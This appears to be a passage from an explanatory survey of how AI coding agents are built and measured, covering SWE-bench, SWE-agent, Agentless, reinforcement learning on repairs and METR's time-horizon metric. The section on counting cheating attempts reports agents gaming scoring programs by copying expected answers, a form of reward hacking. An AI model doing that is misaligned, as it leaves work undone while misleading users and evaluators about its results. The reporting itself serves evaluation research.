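METR tried its metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. From interviews with two of them, METR estimated that cutting it by a further 1% takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. Agents then started from a record set in March 2026, with a budget of about $10,000 per run, enough to pay for a gain of about 4% at the human rate. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when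 METR repeated the measurements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The resulting horizons ran from zero to about $3,000, while the total human effort on the contest was worth an estimated $250,000.

Even if an agent beats a person for the first $1,000 spent, running it again doesn't bring the same gain. According to METR, agents find only certain kinds of improvement, so further spending brings little once they have found those, whereas people go on to find others. Similarly, repeated sampling doesn't help on problems where no attempt has any chance of success.

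The dollar figures are rough. METR's agents ran many experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. A better scaffold would probably waste fewer experiments, though METR doubts it would raise the largest speedup much. METR did not test the models released in the summer of 2026, and it did not measure people working together with agents, which might produce better results than people or agents working alone. If an agent's returns stopped falling below a person's, the two curves would no longer cross, and the agent would have no expenditure horizon.

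## Agents that repair code repositories (from late 2023)

Researchers needed tasks set in whole repositories, and a fair way to grade the solutions, to test whether a tool loop helps with ordinary programming. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user reports a bug or requests a feature by opening an "issue". A programmer responds with a "pull request", a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge into the main code.

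### How SWE-bench is built

Jimenez and colleagues built the benchmark in three stages:

1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories.
2. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests.
3. They ran each pull request's tests on the old code, then applied the rest of the change and ran them again. They kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change and passed after it.

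This left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the new tests. Its patch counts as a success if the new tests pass and the tests of existing behaviour (a median of 51 per task) still pass. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, and the human fix changes about 33 lines.

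In the invoice example, a new test would check that 03/04/2026 means 3 April, and an older test might check the date 25 April. A patch that passed both tests would count as correct even if it broke the bank import, which is untested.

In October 2023 the best model in the trial, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. It had one chance to write a patch and could not run anything. Some of the failures are explained by the keyword formula, BM25, that chose which files it saw. With room for 27,000 tokens of code, BM25 found none of the files that the human had edited for almost half the issues. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files the human had edited, its score rose to 4.8%. When they also showed it where the change belonged, by hiding everything more than 15 lines away from the human's edits, it still resolved only 5.9%.

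Raising the limit on retrieved text from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens increased the average share of the right files found from 30% to 51%, but Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. Many patches also had formatting errors, and only 43% of Claude 2's could be applied to the code. Even if the rest had applied and succeeded at the same rate, its score would have been below 5%.

A model that Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned for the benchmark found the right function in Sphinx, a documentation generator. Its patch made the function behave as if an optional setting were always on. The benchmark's tests caught the mistake, but the model could not run tests before submitting the patch.

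### SWE-agent and its commands

Several of the same researchers then put a model in a loop. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that a model needs its own software interface, much as people need code editors. A person can skim past irrelevant lines, but a model processes every token in its context, and irrelevant ones can hurt its performance.

At each step the model writes a thought and a command, as in ReAct. SWE-agent's commands differ from the ordinary ones in a Linux shell (a program that runs typed commands) in four ways:

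- **Searching:** a search returns a short summary of at most 50 matches. If there are more, the agent sees none of them and gets a suggestion to narrow the query.
- **Reading:** a file opens in a window of 100 lines, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. The agent can scroll or jump to a line.
- **Editing:** one command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. A linter, a program that detects errors without running the code, checks each edit. If the edit introduces a serious error such as a missing bracket, SWE-agent discards it, shows the agent the error and asks for another attempt.
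- **Remembering:** the five most recent results stay in the prompt in full, and SWE-agent reduces each older one to a single line.

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent resolved 12.47% of the full SWE-bench benchmark, compared with 1.31% for the same model with BM25 retrieval and no loop. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 simpler bug fixes, Yang and colleagues also tested a loop that gave the model only the ordinary shell.

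| GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite | Issues resolved | Average cost when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, one answer | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Loop with an ordinary shell | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 18.00% | $1.67 |

The loop alone added about 8 points, and the special commands added another 7. The loop also used far more inference compute. For the price of one successful SWE-agent run, a developer could buy about 13 answers from the retrieval system, but would still have to choose among them.

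Yang and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time to see which commands mattered. Each percentage point on this subset is three issues, so small differences mean little.

| Change to SWE-agent | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No editing command | 10.3% |
| Editing without the linter's check | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
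| Window of 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Whole file shown at once | 12.7% |
| All earlier results kept in full | 15.0% |

Showing search results one at a time, as many editors for people do, was worse than having no search commands. The agent tended to look at every match until it used up its budget or context window. Editing was the most valuable part, but the agent often got stuck there. In just over half of the runs on the full benchmark, the linter rejected at least one edit. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, which fell to 57.2% after one rejection.

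Most failures had a different cause. The researchers used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to sort the failed runs into categories, and its labels matched theirs on 87% of a hand-labelled sample. By this classification, 52% of the failures came from patches that did not solve the problem or solved it too narrowly, and 23.4% came from a series of failed edits. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while failed runs averaged 21. Yang and colleagues therefore doubted that a larger budget would help much.

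### A fixed pipeline instead of an agent

Two months after SWE-agent appeared, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked in *Agentless* whether the model should choose its own actions. An agent might take 30 or 40 steps, and one wrong step could cause errors in all the later ones. In their system, an ordinary program controls what happens next and calls GPT-4o for each piece of work.

1. **Locate.** The model reads the issue and a list of the repository's file names and picks suspicious files. An embedding search suggests others, and the program keeps three. The model then sees only the headings of the functions in those files, chooses some, reads their code and marks the places to edit. It does this last part four times.
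2. **Repair.** For each of the four sets of places, the model writes ten patches, which makes 40 in total.
3. **Select.** The model writes 40 versions of a test for the bug. The program discards those that do not reproduce the bug on the old code and keeps the most common of the rest. It runs the project's existing tests on all the patches and keeps those with the fewest failures, then those that pass the new test. The most common remaining patch wins.

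Agentless resolved 32% of SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.70 per issue, while SWE-agent with the same model resolved 18.3% at $2.53. Using file names, GPT-4o found the right files for 79% of the issues, compared with about 70% for the embedding search.

Agentless chose among 40 patches, while SWE-agent submitted the result of one run, so their comparison mixes the effect of a fixed pipeline with that of repeated sampling and does not show that loops were useless. AutoCodeRover-v2, another agent using GPT-4o, resolved 30.7% of issues, only four issues fewer than Agentless. Its 12-point lead over SWE-agent with the same model suggests that the quality of a scaffold mattered a great deal in 2024. Several commercial systems scored higher still, up to 43%, but their makers had not released the code.

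The selection step was also unreliable. Of the 213 tests that reproduced a bug, only 94 passed on the human programmer's own fix, so more than half would have failed a correct patch. Xia and colleagues reduced this problem by running the project's existing tests first and ignoring the new test when no patch passed it.

*PatchPilot* (2025) identifies a more basic limit of the fixed order, which is that Agentless cannot revise its diagnosis when the patches fail. If it decided that the invoice bug was in the invoice function, all 40 patches could be in the wrong place. An agent in a loop could run a test, see the failure and open the date helper. Whether it did depended on the model, and the models of 2024 often did not recover from a mistake.

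### Training on whole repairs

From 2025, developers increasingly used reinforcement learning on real repairs to teach models to work in the loop. *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this method for a 9-billion-parameter model.

Training starts with a bug in a repository and a set of tests. The model attempts the repair several times, each time in a separate copy of the repository. An attempt, or trajectory, includes every search, edit, command and test run. A program then applies the final patch, runs the tests and gives the attempt a reward r. The next step compares each attempt with the others on the same bug:

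A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) ÷ std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, A_i is its advantage, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Suppose one of four attempts earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug. Training therefore needs tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always.

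Finally, the training program adjusts the weights to increase this quantity, averaged over the attempts:

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i)

The ratio ρ_i is the probability of the attempt under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Increasing the objective makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making a good attempt more than 1.2 times as probable brings no further benefit, which limits how much one lucky success can change the model. A separate penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself.

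A pass-or-fail reward discards information about patches that are nearly right, so Xiao and colleagues used three reward components: whether the patch passes every test, the share of failing tests it fixes, and the share of passing tests it leaves intact. If a project has one failing test and nine passing ones, and the invoice patch that swaps the day and the month fixes the failing test but breaks the test for 25 April, the components are 0, 1 and 8/9. The training program computes a separate advantage for each component and then combines the advantages.

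None of the components rewards searching or testing directly. Both become more common if attempts that include them succeed more often. A useless command in a successful attempt also becomes more likely, and only averaging over many attempts can separate it from the useful ones. Training can also reward a wrong patch if the tests are too weak to reject it.

To supply more suitable bugs, Xiao and colleagues had the model create them. After each round, a second model reads the records of successful and failed attempts and lists recurring mistakes and useful methods. The model in training uses this list to construct repair tasks in real repositories. A program accepts only tasks that are well formed, refer to existing code, have tests that run reliably and have at least one valid repair that those tests can distinguish from the broken code. The model also earns a reward for making a task if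 training on it would change the weights in roughly the same direction as training on a trusted set of tasks.

After three rounds with 12,000 tasks each, the model resolved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 42.6%. The scaffold was the same before and after, so the 7.8-point gain came from training. However, the starting model already scored well, and these figures do not show how much of its score came from earlier training of the same kind.

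Reinforcement learning can train a model that does not control the loop. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) applied it inside a pipeline based on Agentless. The pipeline located the code with a simplified procedure, and the training rewarded the model only for writing the patch. The model could put more of its reasoning into the repair, but the training did not cover the search.

### A hundred lines of scaffold

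In July 2025 the team behind SWE-bench and SWE-agent released mini-SWE-agent, whose core agent code is about 100 lines of Python. It has none of SWE-agent's special commands, and the model's only tool is bash, the standard Linux shell. Each command runs independently, and nothing is removed from the history.

This small program scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4, according to SWE-bench. Anthropic had reported about 70% for the same model with its own unpublished scaffold. With later models, the program's score passed 74%. Its download page, PyPI's *mini-swe-agent*, explains that more capable models have made much of the earlier work on tools and interfaces unnecessary, and recommends the small version as the default.

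Mini-SWE-agent closely resembles the shell-only loop that Yang and colleagues used as a baseline, which resolved 11% of SWE-bench Lite with GPT-4 Turbo. Two years later, the 9-billion-parameter model that Xiao and colleagues trained resolved 36.7% of the same 300 issues using only bash, more than Agentless had resolved with GPT-4o and 40 patches per issue. Some of this rise may come from the newer model having seen the issues and their fixes in training, since both have been public for years. But changing the model clearly raised the score more than SWE-agent's special commands had.

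Models already did some searching and testing before this training became common. In SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo began its successful runs by searching the code or writing a short program to reproduce the bug. From the fifth step on, its most common actions were editing a file and running Python. Newer agents can spend much longer investigating. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines 500 runs by Qwen3-coder, an open coding model. In the 476 runs that changed the project's source code, the model made its first such edit after a median of 60% of its actions. Before that, it read files, ran commands and reproduced bugs.

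### Whether the scaffold still matters

Scaffolds may still matter, even judging by mini-SWE-agent's result. The difference between 65% and 70% is 25 issues out of 500, or one in seven of those that the small scaffold failed to resolve. A bad scaffold can also lower a score by far more than a good one raises it. On *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a Princeton leaderboard that uses a small subset of the tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini at its low reasoning setting scored 54% in SWE-agent and 6% in its other entry.

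Patel and colleagues found that one added step still helped. Their program, PAUSE, blocks the agent's first attempt to edit the source code and sends the record so far to a second model, which has no tools and writes a repair plan. The original agent then continues with the plan in its context. With OpenHands, a widely used open scaffold, they report a 16.8% improvement for Qwen3-coder on SWE-bench Verified. They found that an earlier plan had too little evidence behind it, while a later one had to undo changes the agent had already built on.

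The planner in that experiment was GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another developer, so part of the improvement may come from its knowledge of programming rather than from the pause. Patel and colleagues also applied the method to 223 recorded failures and fixed 79. A second attempt without a plan would probably have fixed some of those too.

The most common comparisons cannot settle the question, because they hold the scaffold constant. SWE-bench now runs every model in mini-SWE-agent to compare the models alone, and does not tune the set-up for higher scores. Epoch AI's reported results for DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with tasks written from scratch, also all come from one scaffold. Willison points out that using the same prompt for every model makes the comparison fair but does not measure the quality of the different harnesses. SWE-bench warns that even results from two versions of mini-SWE-agent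 may not be comparable, because the first extracted commands from the model's text and the second uses the model's built-in format for tool calls.

The scaffold may matter more on longer tasks. Mini-SWE-agent can keep its full history in context when a repair takes a few dozen commands, but a long enough task will exceed any context window, and the scaffold must then select what to keep.

Other parts of a scaffold have nothing to do with how capable the model is. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's own abilities, such as planning, from what the surrounding software provides, such as permission limits and a sandbox (an isolated place to run code). WebGPT was limited to a short list of commands, but an agent with bash can do anything its user account allows. Its operator therefore has to set the limits elsewhere, for example by running it in a container,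 a closed-off environment with its own files. Mini-SWE-agent supports containers, but it can also run directly on a programmer's computer.

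## The length of task an agent can finish (from 2025)

A SWE-bench score does not show how an agent would do on a job ten times as large, and it stops separating agents once they all fix most of the bugs. In March 2025 METR proposed measuring agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined an agent's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people typically need for tasks the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

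Time horizons are measured by how long a task takes a person, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR measures a horizon

The original method had five steps:

1. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and related work. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours.
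2. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
3. Each agent attempted every task about eight times.
4. A program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, the pass mark was a level that people had reached.
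5. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and found the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One of the shortest tasks is to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names, which takes a person three seconds. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, and write a program that applies them. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster while keeping all its functions.

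The curve has this formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length. The fitting program finds values of h and β that fit the agent's record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. A 30-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so x is 2 × 0.6, or 1.2, and the curve gives a 77% chance of success. An eight-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so x is −1.2 and the chance is 23%. Each doubling of task length lowers x by 0.6, whether from one hour to two or from eight to sixteen.

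The 50% success rate is partly an average over easy and hard tasks of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first set of tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The outcome varied between attempts only on the remaining third.

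### From four minutes to sixteen hours

Kwa and colleagues measured models going back to GPT-2, released in 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, reached 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days on average (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). They trusted this doubling time more than any single model's horizon, because tasks that happen to be easy for models raise every estimate together.

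They also read failed attempts by GPT-4 and o1. Repeating an action that had already failed, a common problem with AutoGPT, accounted for 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures but only 2 of o1's 32. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, though the tasks it failed were harder than the ones GPT-4 failed.

By late 2025, few tasks in METR's first set were long enough to test the newest models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for the model, with an upper limit above 20 hours that METR attributed to limited data. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On 3 March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. A month later, Lee (2026)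 listed METR's values in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | First set of tasks | Larger set, before the correction | Larger set, after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | – | 3.5 minutes | about 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | – | – | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | – |
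| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | – | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (added May 2026) | – | – | at least 16 hours |

GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half between the first two columns, although the model had not changed. METR attributes most of such differences to the choice of tasks and random variation between attempts, and only a small part to its new testing software. A horizon therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the set of tasks, so a trend should not mix values from different columns.

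### The update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of measurements, for public models, on 20 November 2026. The new task set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the first set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

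Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures come from the news outlet The Information, as retold in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The work-week figure is rounded and third-hand, so it is less reliable than the earlier values. It is still plausible, because going from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, would mean a doubling about every four months.

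The 3.6-month figure is easy to misread as a sign that progress has sped up again. The original chart showed a doubling time of nearly seven months, not the four months that both press accounts give.

| Period and source | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, first set of tasks | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Since 2024, as of January 2026, before the correction | 89 days | 17 times |
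| November 2026 update, as reported in the press | about 110 days | 10 times |

The new doubling time is much shorter than the long-run one but longer than January's estimate. The tasks and the fitting procedure had both changed by then, so this doesn't show that growth slowed during 2026 either.

Kwa and colleagues projected when agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029 when they extended the whole trend, but extending only the trend for 2024 and 2025 put half the probability in 2027. A 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours after a little over seven months, in the spring of 2027. The measurements so far therefore fit the faster projection, which Kwa and colleagues trusted less because it was based on only seven models.

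The update's other results were less favourable to the agents. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, but Newsroom America reports that METR's own researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Neither kind of work has the quick automatic checks that reinforcement learning relies on in coding and mathematics. A reward is hard to define because an evaluation that looks sensible may turn out months later to measure the wrong thing. According to MIT Technology Review, the main open question is how far gains on checkable tasks carry over to such work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised by the result and welcomed the move to open-ended tests.

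### Few long tasks and estimated times

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that an agent usually finishes and tasks that it usually doesn't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few failures to mark the upper end. Lee gives the resulting confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* in Faster, Please! describes the excitement the result still caused online.

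Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called for them because most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. But timing people on longer tasks takes a lot of work. Having three people attempt a 40-hour task takes three working weeks in total, and some of them will fail. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks outside the shortest group. METR relied on estimated times for 21 of the first 170 tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from early 2026, a METR researcher doubted that the group could make enough new tasks of the same kind to measure agents through the end of the year.

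Errors in the human completion times affect the estimated horizons more than their trend. If every task took a tenth of its stated time, every horizon would be ten times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. At 207 days per doubling, a tenfold error shifts the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by less than two years. The same error would be decisive for a manager choosing today whether to give an agent a two-hour job.

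Kwa and colleagues found a gap of that size between outside contractors and regular maintainers when they timed both on a small number of METR's own repairs. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long because they first had to learn how the code worked. Agents' success was much more closely related to the contractors' times than to the maintainers'. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 12-hour horizon would equal 40 minutes to about two and a half hours of work for someone who knows the project.

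### How to count an attempt that cheats

An agent can sometimes pass the scoring program without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answers and copying them. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it by hand and with language models and keyword searches. Several reviewers then examine the suspicious attempts and decide whether to change their scores.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in four, cheats in four and fails in two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, so its 50% horizon is probably below 16 hours. If METR leaves out the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is four in six, or 67%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%, and the 50% horizon is far above 16 hours.

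How cheating was counted greatly changed the result when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. The higher one requires extending the curve well past the task lengths at which METR considers its measurements reliable, so a modest change in the scores could move it by hundreds of hours.

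The lower figure is more useful to anyone who wants working software, because an attempt that cheats leaves the work undone. It may understate ability, since an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task properly. But an agent that cheats on a large share of long tasks is still a poor candidate for unsupervised work.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. In a company, a task often depends on other people's work, and its goal may change halfway through. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 such complications, which they called messiness. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks.

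When work is very well specified, agents can do better than their measured horizons suggest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, cites agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler. The results were imperfect, but these projects would take a person weeks or months.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, covers the company's own research work. It estimates that in October, agents working alone succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A curve like METR's, fitted to the October figures, would cross 50% at a little over two hours, far below a work week.

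Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from these data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. At 80% success, Naam puts the length of task at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, and calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. Those benchmark-based estimates are Naam's own, derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than METR's measurements. The difference between contractors and experienced staff could also explain much of the gap. If OpenAI's hours are those of researchers who know the code, adjusting for METR's factor of 5 to 18 would reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to roughly 2- to 7-fold, which messiness and other differences would have to explain.

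Naam's objection damages forecasts more than the measure itself. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Naam finds that at 80% success OpenAI's real tasks lengthened much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict. If that continues, messiness slows agents' improvement as well as lowering their performance, contrary to what Kwa and colleagues found in 2025. Four months at one company is a short record for deciding which finding is right.

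In a smaller test, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of the six had the highest scores on its capabilities index.

### Leaving an agent alone

A 50% horizon is useful for comparing agents and for a first guess at which jobs are worth trying, but it is not how long an agent can safely run unattended. Agents fail half their attempts at tasks of that length. For the models in the original study, the task length at which 80% of attempts succeeded was four to six times shorter.

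The horizon also does not show which tasks an agent will fail. GPT-5's results suggest that, on many tasks, it is nearly certain either to succeed or to fail, so an agent's record on similar work is a better guide than the length of the task. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

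Dividing work into short, separate tasks makes each one more likely to succeed, but someone still has to find the failures. Suppose the invoice firm has 20 unrelated bugs that would each take a contractor half an hour. METR would treat these as 20 half-hour tasks, not one ten-hour task. The agent in the worked example, with its two-hour horizon, would fix about 15. METR's scoring program would identify the other five, but the firm has only its own tests, which already missed the bank import.

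## Why success falls on longer tasks, and what high reliability costs (2025 and 2026)

Suppose the invoice firm can't release its program until the agent has fixed all 20 bugs. The agent has a 77% chance of fixing each one, so if the repairs are independent, its chance of fixing all 20 is 0.77^20, or about 0.5%. On METR's curve, the same agent has a 20% chance of completing a single task that would take a person ten hours. Both jobs contain ten hours of human work, yet the second predicted chance is nearly 40 times the first. Which prediction is more accurate for a given job depends on how failures accumulate as work gets longer, which researchers have disputed since 2025.

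### Steps that must all succeed

In the simplest model, a task has n independent steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task. The whole task then succeeds with probability p^n. The chance of success falls to about 50% at 69 steps when p is 99%, and at 693 steps when p is 99.9%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged this to give the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s:

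H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a model that must succeed 80% of the time can attempt only 22 steps. The computer scientist Yann LeCun had used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task the model can finish, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. Scores on short tests can therefore level off while the feasible task length keeps doubling.

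The formula leaves out recovery. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten. Its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it reaches 693 steps instead of 69. Coding agents have some chance of doing this, because a failed test or an error message can reveal the mistake.

It also treats all steps as equally risky. In the invoice repair, the agent almost never fails to open the date helper, but it often fails to notice that the bank import depends on it. If 68 steps never fail and one fails half the time, the chance of success is 50%, and adding a hundred more steps that never fail would not reduce it.

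### Errors that follow from earlier errors

To test whether accuracy per step stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary pairing five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

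All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer, but every model's accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

This decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that had a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm, although models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect in this condition. Adding errors lowered accuracy further, even in the largest models.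 Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A plausible cause is that models work by predicting the next token, and the likeliest continuation of a context full of errors is another error.

Reasoning models did not show the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reinforcement learning may have made them less inclined to continue a pattern. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the prompt, so they worked out each turn from scratch. Deleting old turns helped the other models, but only because this task requires nothing from earlier turns except the latest total. When asked to recheck their totals, the Gemma3 models improved at first and then ran out of context, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

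In a second test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model all the words at once and looked for the largest number of words for which it gave the right total at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek's V3, answering directly, managed at most six words, while the reasoning model R1 managed over 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in about 9,750 steps.

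That error rate is weak evidence about software repair, where a step can be much harder than a lookup and an addition. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed agent runs on more realistic tasks, and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in 48% of the failures on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop and 20% on GAIA, a test of general assistant work.

These judgements are subjective, and they can't establish whether one failure caused the next, which editing the record can test. SWE-agent's edits, for example, were much less likely to succeed after one rejection. The failed attempt may have misled the model, but difficult edits are also more likely to fail the first time. An unedited record can't separate these explanations, and studies of time horizons have had the same problem.

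### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced the count of steps with the time a person would need. His model assumes a constant hazard rate, which means that the chance of fatal failure per minute of human work is the same throughout the task, given success so far. The chance of completing a task of length t is then:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

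Here h is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

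METR's curve is log-logistic. Written in the same form, it is:

S(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

As before, β is the slope, but the earlier example used base-2 logarithms, so its β of 0.6 equals a slope of about 0.87 here. The table applies both curves to a 40-hour horizon, roughly the figure reported in the press for the best public models in November 2026.

| Success rate required | Task length, constant hazard | Task length, log-logistic with slope 0.8 |
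|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 12.9 hours | 7.1 hours |
| 90% | 6.1 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 26 seconds |

All rows below the first are extrapolations, and the slope of 0.8 is illustrative, not measured from any particular model. Constant hazard makes the 80% length about a third of the 50% length, while the curve in the second column makes it less than a fifth. The models in METR's original study had 80% lengths between a quarter and a sixth of their 50% lengths, which fits the second column better.

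Almost no evidence exists on 99% reliability. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 independent successes in a row, and one faulty scoring program would invalidate the series.

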